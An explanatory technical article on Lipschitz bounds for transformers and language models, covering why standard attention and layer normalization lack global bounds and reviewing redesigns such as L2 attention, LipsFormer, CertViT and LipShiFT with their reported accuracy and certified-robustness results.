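# Enforcing Lipschitz bounds in transformers and language models

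## What is a Lipschitz bound, and what would one promise for a language model?

A Lipschitz bound is a guaranteed limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. It is named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote down such a condition in an 1864 study of Fourier series and later used it to show when a differential equation has only one solution. In machine learning, the function is a neural network, and the bound limits how sharply the network can react to a small change in its input. Standard transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no such bound, and several research groups tried to give them one between 2023 and 2025.

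Formally, a function f has Lipschitz bound K if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

where the double bars stand for some measure of length. Any K that satisfies the inequality counts, however generous. The *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest K that does. So the function f(x) = 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, while 5 is also a valid bound for it, and so is a million.

A *global* bound holds for all inputs, while a *local* bound holds only near one input or inside a limited region. The function f(x) = x² has no global bound because its slope grows without limit, but between −1 and 1 it has a local constant of 2, the steepest slope on that interval. Similarly, as Scaman and Virmaux (2018) explain in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, the constant of a network with many inputs and outputs is the largest factor by which its matrix of derivatives can stretch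 a vector, taken over all inputs.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A language model first looks up an *embedding* for each token, a vector of several hundred numbers or more, and then works with the resulting sequence of vectors. Lipschitz bounds for language models start from these vectors because there is no obvious way to change text by a distance of 0.1.

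The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. In the *attention* block, three weight matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies a token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, which gives one score per key, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. Attention in this form has no global Lipschitz bound, because the query and the key multiplied to give each score both depend on the input. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

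The stack also uses *residual connections*, which add each block's input to its output, giving x + block(x), so the block only has to compute a correction. *Layer normalization* rescales each token's vector to a standard size, which keeps the numbers from growing too large during training.

### Measuring vectors and matrices

A Lipschitz bound means little unless we specify how to measure distance. The familiar choice is Euclidean length, or the L2 norm, under which the vector (3, 4) has length 5.

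The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. It equals the matrix's largest singular value, where the singular values are the stretch factors along the matrix's own set of perpendicular directions. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3, because it sends (1, 0) to (3, 0) and stretches no vector by more than that. If a layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, its Lipschitz constant under L2 is exactly the matrix's spectral norm, since the fixed vector cancels when you subtract one output from another.

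A vector's Euclidean length grows with its number of entries, even when the entries stay the same size. A vector of 768 ones has length about 27.7. The *RMS (root mean square) norm* divides the length by the square root of the dimension, so this vector has RMS norm 1, and (3, 4) has RMS norm about 3.54.

The *RMS-to-RMS norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's RMS norm. For a square matrix, it equals the spectral norm. For a matrix with 256 inputs and 1,024 outputs, a typical shape for the first matrix of an MLP block, it is √(256/1,024) times the spectral norm, or half of it, so a spectral norm of 2 corresponds to an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1.

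A prompt is a sequence of vectors. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, by Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, the main 2025 work on language models, measures the size of such a sequence with the *max-over-tokens RMS norm*, which is the largest RMS norm of any token's vector. For example, three tokens with RMS norms of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.7 give 1.0. In this norm, moving a single token's vector by 0.1 counts as the same distance as moving every vector in a 1,000-token prompt by 0.1, whereas in plain Euclidean length the second change is almost 32 times larger. A bound of 10 in one norm can therefore guarantee something quite different from a bound of 10 in another.

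### From single layers to a whole network

Nearly all of the calculation of a network's Lipschitz bound uses two rules. When one function feeds into another, their bounds multiply, so if the first enlarges distances by a factor of at most K₁ and the second by a factor of at most K₂, the pair has bound K₁ · K₂. When two functions receive the same input and the network adds their outputs, their bounds add, so the result has bound K₁ + K₂. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives short proofs of both.

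Layer bounds multiply, so the bound for a whole network can grow quickly with depth. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A residual connection x + block(x) has bound 1 + K, where K is the block's bound and the 1 comes from passing x through unchanged, so even a block with a bound of 1 gives a factor of 2. Newhouse and colleagues point out that this doubling can happen, because if a block returns its input unchanged, the output is 2x.

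The product rule often overestimates the true constant. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next matrix does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product rule gives 4, but applying both leaves every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The rule is exact only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux analyzed an idealized case where these directions are random and each matrix has one dominant singular value. They found that a more careful bound is smaller than the product by a factor of about π for every activation layer, or roughly a hundredfold for a network with five linear layers and four activation layers between them.

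In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) calculated a bound for a small image classifier with ordinary training. It was about 40 times the steepest slope their search found anywhere, though some of that gap may exist because the search missed the steepest point. The steepest slope they found anywhere was only 1.13 times the steepest slope near the individual images, so in that network the looseness of the calculation mattered much more than the difference between local and global slopes.

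Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Approximating it is also hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, for two common alternatives to Euclidean distance, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a loose approximation, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (a widely held conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time). For networks with three layers, approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) extends such hardness results to convex networks, which one might have hoped were easier.

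These are worst-case results, so particular networks may still be easy. With five or fewer inputs, a simple grid search is enough. But a transformer has hundreds of inputs per token, and all the work on transformers uses upper bounds. A lower bound, such as the steepest slope a search finds, is easier to get but can't support a guarantee, because the network may be steeper elsewhere.

### Turning a bound into a guarantee

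For a model that picks the option with the highest score, a bound becomes useful together with the *margin*, the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Suppose the scores have L2 bound L and the input moves by a distance r. Then the vector of scores moves by at most L · r. For the runner-up to overtake, the gap between two particular scores has to close, and the most efficient way to close it is to lower one score and raise the other equally. A move of length s in the space of scores can therefore shrink the gap by at most √2 · s. Put these together and the top choice cannot change as long as

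r < margin / (√2 · L)

This distance is the *certified radius*. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for other norms.

With a margin of 3, a bound of 10 gives a radius of 3 / 14.1, or about 0.21, and a bound of 1,024 gives a radius of about 0.002. A language model's options are the tokens in its vocabulary, so the first certificate would mean that no shift of the input vectors shorter than 0.21 can change the most likely next token. But replacing a word might always shift the vectors by more than that. A bound in the max-over-tokens RMS norm needs converting to L2 before it goes into the formula.

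A Lipschitz bound certifies nothing without a margin. A model that gives every token the same score on every input has a bound of 0, but it has no top choice to protect. Anyone can also turn a model with bound 10 into a model with bound 1 by dividing all its logits by 10, as Newhouse and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Béthune and colleagues. The margin of 3 then becomes 0.3 and the certified radius is still 0.21, so knowing only that a model is 1-Lipschitz tells you very little about its robustness.

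It is just as easy to mistake a large margin for robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard image classifier, a ResNet-56, around one photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

This is why people who want certificates also train for margin. Tsuzuku and colleagues pick a target radius c and, during training, add √2 · c · L to every score except that of the correct class, so the network achieves a low loss only if the correct class wins by at least that much. They note that if c is extremely large, the best network is a constant function, which is very robust but useless.

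A certificate means only that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the radius. It also depends on L being a true upper bound in the software as well as in the mathematics. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference code of a well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius within which adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to fool the model) existed.

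### Why people want one

The oldest reason to want a Lipschitz bound is adversarial examples. Testing a model against known attacks doesn't show how it will handle other attacks. Tsuzuku and colleagues recount that many of the defences in papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, were found inadequate soon after the papers were accepted. A certificate covers every input within its radius. Other methods also give guarantees, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, needs many runs of the model and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. With a known Lipschitz bound, one ordinary run of the model is enough to certify an input.

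For transformers, the more immediate benefit of a Lipschitz bound is probably more stable training. Large runs can become unstable when attention scores or logits grow too large, and engineers add extra normalization to counter this. Newhouse and colleagues hypothesize that enforcing a bound would address such instabilities directly. When an optimizer changes an early layer's weights, the input to every later layer changes too, so limiting how strongly those layers react to their input also limits how much one update can change the output. Similar reasoning applies to rounding weights to lower precision, and to differential privacy, where the designer has to know how much noise will hide the influence of one training example.

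Certification is further off. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks, and they think the work on transformers so far is better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

Results from Newhouse and colleagues prompted much of the discussion. Their 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. The version that matched the baseline had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. These results raise the questions of how much enforcing a bound reduces accuracy, how much more training data it requires, and whether the resulting bound is small enough to be meaningful.

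## Why does an ordinary transformer have no Lipschitz bound?

An ordinary transformer has no global Lipschitz bound because its attention blocks have none. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this for standard dot-product attention in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Layer normalization can also greatly magnify tiny differences, and residual connections can double the bound at every block.

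### A two-token example

Attention is hard to bound because the input does two jobs. It supplies the values, and it also sets the weights that average them. Two tokens are enough to see the effect. Let each be a single number, x and t, and set the query, key and value weights to 1. The first token's score with itself is x · x, and its score with the second token is x · t. Softmax then gives the second token the weight

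w = 1 / (1 + e^(x² − xt))

and the first token's output is (1 − w) · x + w · t.

When x = 0, both scores are 0 whatever t is, so the weights are 1/2 each and the output is t/2. If x now moves slightly away from 0, w changes at a rate of t/4, and the output changes at a rate of

(1 − w) + (t/4) · (t − x) = 1/2 + t²/4

This slope is 25.5 at t = 10 and 2,500.5 at t = 100, and it exceeds any proposed bound K once t is large enough.

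The 1/2 comes from plain averaging. The t²/4 comes from t acting as both a key and a value. As a key, it sets how quickly the weight shifts toward the second token, and as a value, it sets how far that shift moves the output. If the weights were fixed, only the averaging term would remain, and the slope could never exceed 1.

The steep stretch is narrow. At t = 100, increasing x from 0 to 0.01 raises the output from 50 to about 73, and increasing it to 0.1 raises the output almost to 100. Beyond that, the second token has nearly all the weight, so a further small increase in x barely changes the output. A larger t makes the stretch steeper and narrower.

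Kim and colleagues show that the slope is unbounded in general. The slope of a token's output with respect to that token contains the variance of all the tokens, weighted by attention. In the example, the values 0 and t with equal weights have variance t²/4. In a longer sequence, a token equal to zero attends equally to every token, and the variance of the others can be arbitrarily large. The result holds for Euclidean length and the other common norms, and for any number of attention heads (parallel copies of attention with their own weights). Adding constant bias terms to the queries and keys generally doesn't help, because some other token then has a query of zero. When Kim and colleagues searched for steep inputs to a trained attention layer, the slope kept rising as long as they optimized it. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still classify dot-product attention as locally but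 not globally Lipschitz.

The lack of a bound might matter for training as well as for certificates. Kim and colleagues expect instability when some tokens are close to zero and others are large. In their character-level language-modelling experiments, transformers with dot-product attention and a fixed learning rate failed to train beyond 10 layers, while deeper ones with a Lipschitz form of attention trained stably. That fits their explanation, but the replacement also changed the attention formula, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

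### Softmax is not the cause

Softmax has a small global Lipschitz bound even though it exponentiates its inputs, so it does not explain why transformers lack one. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the constant is exactly 1/2 in every ℓp norm, a family that includes Euclidean length, the sum of absolute values and the largest absolute value. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and one had claimed 1/4. Nair credits Yudin and colleagues with an earlier proof that 1/2 is a valid bound for Euclidean length.

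The proof uses the derivatives of softmax. If softmax gives option i the probability s, raising that option's score raises its own probability at a rate of s(1 − s) and lowers the other probabilities at the same total rate. The absolute rates therefore add up to 2s(1 − s), which peaks at 1/2 when s = 1/2. Because the matrix of derivatives is symmetric, this limit applies to both its rows and its columns, and an interpolation inequality extends it to all the other ℓp norms. Softmax comes arbitrarily close to the limit when two options share almost all the probability equally.

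Nair also measured how close real models come to the bound of 1/2. He ran 100 prompts from each of two question sets through GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, extracted the attention scores just before softmax, and perturbed them slightly at random. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical reasoning, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3. These are maxima over many heads, layers and tokens, so they are a poor guide to typical attention, but they do show that a constant much smaller than 1/2 would be unsafe for these models.

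The slope becomes unbounded earlier, when attention multiplies the query by the key. In the two-token example, the score x · t changes t times as fast as x, and t can be arbitrarily large. The weights then multiply the values, which introduces the second factor of t.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The division prevents a Lipschitz bound because the standard deviation can be close to zero.

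Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A token with entries (a, −a), where a is positive, has mean 0 and standard deviation a, so with a gain of 1 and no offset it becomes (1, −1), however small a is. Swapping the token's entries changes the output to (−1, 1). With a = 0.001, the swap moves the input by about 0.0028 and the output by about 2.8, a factor of 1,000. In general the factor is 1/a, so it grows without limit as the variance of the entries approaches zero. A global bound has to cover such tokens even if they are rare.

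In practice, software adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. Kim and colleagues show that this makes layer normalization Lipschitz, with a bound proportional to 1/√ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, 1/√ε is about 316, which is very large for an operation that a transformer usually applies twice per layer. Their bound, proved for vectors measured by their largest entry, also grows with the number of entries per token, though this growth would disappear if their conjecture about the worst case is true.

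### Residual connections

A residual connection adds 1 to each block's Lipschitz bound, and these bounds multiply across blocks, which makes the total bound larger but not infinite. If every block in a 12-layer transformer has a bound of 1 before its residual connection is added, the 24 blocks together have a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

An attention block returns its input unchanged, which is the worst case, when every token in a sequence is the same vector and the value matrix is the identity. The weighted average of the tokens is then that same vector, whatever the weights are, so x + block(x) is 2x. Trained blocks presumably don't just copy their input, but a bound that uses only each block's K must allow for it. Taking a weighted average of x and block(x) instead of their sum avoids the doubling.

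### What holds when inputs are limited in size

The two-token example needs t to grow without limit. If every token vector has Euclidean length at most R, attention does have a bound. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for one attention head and a sequence of n such tokens, the Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n )

Here ‖V‖ is the spectral norm of the value matrix. The matrix A is KᵀQ / √k, where K and Q are the key and query matrices and k is the length of a query vector. The bound uses the Euclidean distance between whole sequences. In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and with this masking 4n + 1 becomes n + 1. The bound for several heads is the sum of each head's bound times the spectral norm of its output matrix.

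Unless R is small, the R⁴ term dominates, and the bound for masked attention is roughly √3 · ‖V‖ · ‖A‖ · R² · √n. This bound quadruples if the tokens double in size or the sequence becomes 16 times longer. The R² corresponds to the t² in the two-token example. The bounds also have some slack. For two tokens of size at most 10, with all weights equal to 1, the unmasked formula gives about 520, while the slope in the example is 25.5.

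The √n arises because all n outputs can depend on the same token. If every token puts its full attention weight on one token, and that token moves by 0.1, then all n outputs move by 0.1 (assuming the value matrix is the identity). The Euclidean length of the combined change is therefore 0.1 · √n. In the max-over-tokens RMS norm, the input and output changes have the same size, so this source of growth disappears.

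Castin and colleagues also proved that the √n growth is real. When V is the identity, the constant is at least √(n − 1) / 2 as long as

n ≤ 1 + e^(2R²γ)

where γ is the larger of two numbers computed from the real eigenvalues of A: the smallest one with its sign reversed, and one eighth of the largest. In the trained GPT-2 and BERT (an older language model from Google), they found that R²γ is of the order of 100 to 1,000. Even at 100, the condition holds for sequences of up to about 10⁸⁷ tokens, so it holds for every real prompt.

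This tightness is weaker than it may sound. The lower bound grows with n but doesn't depend on R, while the upper bound also grows with R². Castin and colleagues confirm that growth with R² can happen, using constructions like Kim's. But their proof that both kinds of growth occur together applies to sequences of about e^(2R²γ) tokens, far longer than any real sequence. For realistic prompts, the true worst case could therefore be well below the upper bound.

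There is some reason to think that the local Lipschitz constant is usually smaller than the worst case. Castin and colleagues also looked at what happens when n stays fixed and all the tokens grow. Outside a set of sequences with zero volume, such as those with exact ties between scores, the local constant ends up at no more than about ‖V‖ · √n, regardless of R. This is because softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, so small changes in the scores have almost no effect. In the two-token example, x = 0 is such a tie, and the slope falls off quickly on either side of it.

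For extremely long sequences, a different bound takes over, which does not depend on n at all:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²)

With ‖A‖R² = 100, the exponential alone is about 10⁸⁷, so the √n formula is much smaller at any length that people use.

Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constants of attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. For pretrained BERT and a randomly initialized GPT-2, the constant grew roughly as n^(1/4), which is a factor of about 2.7 over that range, compared with about 7 for √n. On adversarial sequences, with one token apart from a cluster of identical ones, the constant did grow as √n. For pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √n even on real text. Castin and colleagues suspect this happened because longer sequences had larger tokens after normalization, so R rose along with n.

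### Why a finite vocabulary is not enough

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) uses Lipschitz bounds for attention on bounded inputs to prove limits on how much a prompt can teach a model. It argues that restricting attention to bounded inputs is not a significant limitation in practice, because a language model can receive only a finite number of different tokens. For token embeddings, this is right. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 embeddings, and the length of the longest can serve as R.

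But the existence of a bound is a very weak property here. Any function on a finite set of distinct points has a Lipschitz bound, namely the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of points. That ratio can be enormous, particularly if two nearby inputs have very different outputs. Kim and colleagues stress that you can't infer the size of a function's constant from the fact that it is Lipschitz.

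According to Meyer and colleagues, the longest embeddings in BERT-base have length around 30. For R = 30, a sequence of 512 tokens (the most that BERT accepts), and matrices V and A with spectral norm 1, the unmasked formula gives a bound of about 70,000 for a single head. If the whole model had that bound, a margin of 3 would give a certified radius of about 0.00003, for vectors of length up to 30.

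The vocabulary limits only the first layer's input. Every later layer receives the output of the layers before it, and the size of that output depends on weights that change during training. Kim and colleagues suggest passing each layer's input through a function such as a sigmoid, which maps every number into a fixed range, but they warn that the gradients could vanish when the sigmoid saturates.

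Transformers already limit the size of attention's input in another way, through layer normalization. Castin and colleagues point out that R then depends only on the normalization's parameters. For RMSNorm, a simpler variant that rescales each token without subtracting the mean, they show that normalization followed by attention is the same as projecting each token onto a sphere of radius 1 and applying attention with rescaled matrices. They propose using their formula with R = 1 to bound the two steps together. However, the projection's slope is unlimited near zero, since two tiny vectors pointing in opposite directions land on opposite sides of the sphere. The formula covers both steps only if tokens stay a minimum distance from zero before normalization, and nothing in an ordinary transformer guarantees that.

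## How can attention be redesigned so that it has one?

Ordinary attention has no Lipschitz bound because a token's size affects both the scores and the values, and nothing limits that size. Most redesigns get a finite bound by changing how the model computes the scores, so that a very large token can no longer make them change arbitrarily fast. Getting a small bound is much harder, especially for long sequences. Most of the published tests are on images, not text.

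### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement in the same paper in which they proved that dot-product attention has no bound. Their *L2 attention* compares a query with a key by the distance between them:

score(i, j) = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d

where d is the length of a query vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights as before, so a token attends most to tokens whose keys are close to its query. The bound holds only if queries and keys use the same weight matrix, which puts every token at distance zero from itself.

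The two-token example shows why this works. With all weights equal to 1 and no scaling, the second token gets weight w = 1 / (1 + e^((x − t)²)), and the slope of the first token's output is

(1 − w) + 2(t − x)² · w(1 − w)

The squared distance can be huge, but w shrinks exponentially as the distance grows, so their product stays small. The slope is at most about 1.3 for every t, whereas with dot-product attention it was 2,500.5 at t = 100.

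In a longer sequence, many distant tokens can together receive a large share of the weight. If 999 tokens sit at the same point, they share half the weight when their squared distance from the first token is ln(999), or about 6.9, and the slope there is about 4. The worst case grows slowly with sequence length because the logarithm does. For a sequence of N tokens measured by its largest entry, Kim and colleagues proved a bound that grows like log N − log log N. The bound for Euclidean distance has a further factor of √N, for the same reason as in dot-product attention.

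Kim and colleagues used the bound to build an invertible form of attention, since x can be recovered from x + f(x) whenever f has a Lipschitz bound below 1, and tested it on character-level language modelling. *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) gives better evidence of how much accuracy is lost. Gupta and Verma replaced the dot-product attention with L2 attention in 14 vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They kept the other layers fixed while the new attention adapted. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 image classes, fell by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

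Distance-based scores are also used for calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right. LRFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, combines a distance-based similarity with a Lipschitz regularizer to reduce overconfidence. The motivation is that dot-product attention may map very different inputs to similar outputs, so the model's confidence doesn't drop when an input is unfamiliar.

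### LipsFormer

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, replaced nearly every part of a vision transformer that lacks a Lipschitz bound with a Lipschitz alternative, aiming for stable training rather than certificates. Transformers are most unstable at the start of training, so engineers usually use *warmup*, which starts with a very small learning rate and raises it gradually. Qi and colleagues argue that a network made of Lipschitz parts shouldn't need warmup.

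Their *scaled cosine similarity attention* computes

ν · softmax(τ · Q · Kᵀ) · V

where ν and τ are single numbers, either fixed or learned. The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values after normalization. For example, a token x has the query

q = Wx / √(‖Wx‖² + ε)

Every query, key and value therefore has length below 1, however large the token is, so every score lies between −τ and τ. The constant ε prevents division by zero when Wx is zero. Queries and keys can have different weight matrices, which Qi and colleagues see as an advantage over L2 attention, because sharing one matrix, as L2 attention does, limits what attention can express.

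In the two-token example, with ν = 1 and a very large t, the slope at x = 0 is

(1/2 + τ/4) / √ε

So the slope no longer depends on t, but it does depend on ε. Qi and colleagues set τ to 12, which would give a slope of about 1,100 with ε = 10⁻⁵.

Their Theorem 1 gives a bound for one attention head on N tokens in Euclidean distance:

(2ν / √ε) · [ N(N − 1)τ‖W_K‖ + (N − 1)τ‖W_Q‖ + N‖W_V‖ ]

where the double bars stand for the spectral norms of the key, query and value matrices. The first term grows as N². Swin, one of the two vision transformers that Qi and colleagues modified, applies attention within windows of 49 patches. For N = 49, spectral norms of 1, ν = 1, τ = 12 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the theorem gives about 18 million.

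This bound is much looser than it needs to be. Nair removes a factor of 2 by using the exact constant of softmax, 1/2, where Qi and colleagues had used (N − 1)/N. The N² growth is also unnecessary. Q, K and V each have N rows of length below 1, so their spectral norms are at most √N. A change in the keys changes the scores by at most τ√N times as much. Softmax passes on at most half of that, and multiplying by V contributes another factor of √N, for a total of τN/2. The queries contribute the same amount, and the values contribute √N. With the settings above, this gives about 190,000, a hundred times smaller but still far too large for a useful certificate.

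*CenterNorm* replaces layer normalization. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and multiplies by D/(D − 1), where D is the number of entries, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its Lipschitz bound is D/(D − 1), about 1.01 for 96 entries, which Qi and colleagues round to 1. *Spectral initialization* divides each weight matrix in the convolutions and MLP blocks by its largest singular value before training, so these matrices start with a spectral norm of 1.

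*Weighted residual connections* compute x + α · f(x), where α is a learned vector that starts small. If the network has M blocks, α starts at 1/M and no block has a bound above κ, then the network's bound is at most (1 + κ/M)^M, which is always below e^κ (their Theorem 2). For κ = 1 the bound is below 2.72 at any depth, compared with 17 million for 24 ordinary residual blocks. But κ has to be small for this to help. For the κ of 190,000 from above, e^κ has more than 80,000 digits.

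### What LipsFormer achieved on images

Qi and colleagues trained their models on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) without warmup, and compared the results with those published for Swin and CSwin, which used warmup. The table shows the percentage of test images each model classified correctly.

| Size | Swin | LipsFormer-Swin | CSwin | LipsFormer-CSwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
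| Tiny | 81.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Small | 83.0 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| Base | 83.5 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.6 |

LipsFormer is more accurate than its counterpart in every comparison, so the redesigned parts don't prevent good accuracy. It is less clear whether the Lipschitz property produced the gains, because the LipsFormer models are also slightly larger and include extra convolution layers. When Qi and colleagues removed those layers from the tiny CSwin version of LipsFormer and trained it for 100 epochs, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 80.7%, a drop about as large as the model's whole advantage over CSwin.

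The stability results are more convincing. In the same 100-epoch setting, the network diverged when Qi and colleagues put dot-product attention back and failed to converge with layer normalization, but it trained with L2 attention and reached 81.3%. The network also diverged when α started at 0.4, while starting values from 0.1 to 0.3 all worked. Adding warmup gave 81.2%, slightly worse than no warmup. Spectral initialization did no better than the standard Xavier initialization, with both at 81.6%, so a starting spectral norm of exactly 1 doesn't seem to matter much for training.

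Qi and colleagues did all of these tests without warmup, apart from that one run. Ordinary transformers use dot-product attention and layer normalization and do train with warmup, so the ablations show that LipsFormer needs its own parts to train without it.

### Why LipsFormer doesn't guarantee a bound after training

Qi and colleagues designed the bound for the start of training, and their method doesn't constrain the weights afterwards. Spectral initialization happens once, and the optimizer then changes the matrices at every step. In their tiny Swin version, the average size of α grew before it levelled off. The trained network still has a finite bound if ε is positive, because any particular weight matrix has a finite spectral norm, but nobody chose that bound in advance. Qi and colleagues note that one could keep α and the CenterNorm gains within a fixed range during training. By their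 analysis, a preset bound would also require limits on the query, key and value matrices.

Newhouse and colleagues report that the official LipsFormer code sets the constant ε to 0 when it normalizes queries and keys, which may make a Lipschitz bound impossible. With ε = 0, normalization can magnify the difference between two very short queries without limit, just as layer normalization does for tokens whose entries barely vary. Theorem 1 contains 1/√ε, so it gives no finite bound. Setting ε to 0 might do no harm if queries and keys never come close to zero in practice, but a global bound has to hold for every input, including any where they do.

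LipsFormer's image results are evidence about training stability, but they are little evidence of what a network with an enforced bound can do. Qi and colleagues didn't measure the Lipschitz constants of their trained models or test them against adversarial examples, and they left language tasks to future work.

### Certifying vision transformers

Gupta and Verma wanted certificates, but training large transformers from scratch under a Lipschitz constraint is expensive, so they started from pretrained networks.

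CertViT first switches the network to L2 attention, then alternates two steps on each layer separately. The first step subtracts a small amount, 0.01 in the experiments, from the absolute value of every weight and sets the smallest weights to zero. The second adjusts the weights to keep the layer's outputs on the training data close to the original outputs. After enough rounds, CertViT fine-tunes the whole network in the ordinary way. The first step acts on individual weights, so it lowers the spectral norm only indirectly, and the method doesn't set a weight limit in advance.

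Switching a tiny ImageNet transformer, ViT-T/16, to L2 attention gave it a finite Lipschitz bound, but at about 2 × 10²⁷ the bound was too large to be useful. CertViT reduced it to 10.9. Accuracy was 63.0% with dot-product attention, 62.5% with L2 attention and 57.9% after CertViT.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen size. The usual radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, in Euclidean distance, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. This covers only very small changes. An attacker could change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or every colour value in a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture by less than a tenth of a level.

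At this radius, ViT-T/16 had a certified accuracy of 21.7%. A similar small model, DeiT-T, reached 17.3%, with a clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) of 67.2%, down from 72.6%. The other 12 models had a certified accuracy of 0%. Gupta and Verma attribute this to the models' very loose bounds, which increase with depth and the number of parameters. The next smallest bound was 72.9, for ViT-S/16. By the formula for the certified radius, a bound of 10.9 requires a margin of about 2.2 at this radius, while 72.9 requires about 14.6.

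Residual connections make such small bounds hard to reach. ViT-T/16 has 24 residual blocks, each of which adds a function of its input to that input. If the rest of the network has a bound of 1, the product rule gives 10.9 only when these functions have an average bound of about 0.1, so their outputs can change very little relative to their inputs.

CertViT also did worse on harder datasets. A small transformer certified 54.5% of MNIST's handwritten digits at the much larger radius of 1.58. At a radius of 36/255, the figures were 33.1% on CIFAR-10 (10 classes of small colour photographs), 9.1% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 2.3% on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

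A model with a certified accuracy of zero may still be hard to fool. Gupta and Verma also attacked the models with projected gradient descent, which searches for a small change to an image that causes a mistake. After CertViT, ViT-S/16 classified 51.3% of 1,000 images correctly under attack, slightly more than the original model's 48.2%. A stronger attack might have found more failures, but the gap between the attack result and the certificate is so large that the bound is probably very loose.

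### Replacing attention with a shift

*LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) avoids the problem of bounding attention by removing it. It builds on ShiftViT, an earlier vision network in which each block moves a small part of every patch's vector to neighbouring patches and leaves the rest in place. This shift has no weights or softmax. Because it only moves numbers around, it can't increase the distance between two inputs, so its Lipschitz bound is 1 for any number of patches.

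Menon and colleagues also changed the rest of the network to keep its bound low. They used CenterNorm and replaced GELU, a common activation function with a bound of about 1.12, with one that has a bound of 1. They replaced the MLP with a block that has a linear residual connection, which tightens the bound because x + Wx = (I + W)x, and the norm of I + W can be much smaller than 1 + ‖W‖. They trained with a loss that favors a large margin relative to the bound, similar to the margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues.

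The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at 36/255, as Menon and colleagues report them. The last row shows the strongest convolutional network in their comparison.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| LipShiFT with extra generated training images | 73.6 / 65.2 | 44.5 / 35.8 | – |
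| CHORD LiResNet, with generated images | 87.0 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |

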